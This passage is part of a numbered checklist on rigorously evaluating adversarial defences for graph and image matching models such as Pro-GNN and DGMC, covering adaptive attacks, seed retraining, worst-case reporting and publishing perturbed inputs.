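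4. **Attack each defended matcher separately.** The attack should pass through the whole defence and use a loss based on score gaps. For network alignment, the tester should retrain the matcher on the altered networks with several random seeds. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that some changes fooled Pro-GNN only when it trained with the same seed as during the attack.

5. **Add a search without gradients.** This is cheap for keypoints. It is expensive for poisoned networks, where every candidate attack requires new training, so a tester could search against a fixed matcher and retrain only for the most harmful candidates.

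6. **Report the worst result.** An altered network affects all its nodes at once, so the right figure is the lowest overall accuracy under any single attack. Photographs are different, because an attacker can choose a separate attack for each pair. Suppose one attack leaves two pairs with 0% and 80% accuracy, and another leaves them with 80% and 0%. Each attack averages 40%, but an attacker who picks the better one for each pair gets 0%.

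7. **Test the attacks too.** A larger budget should not raise accuracy, a targeted attack should beat random changes, and a very large budget should reduce a matcher to guessing. If any of these fails, the attack needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions about the defence.

8. **Publish the altered inputs.** With the altered AS networks and the list of matches, anyone could run DGMC and find out whether 45.1% or 1.3% is closer to the truth.
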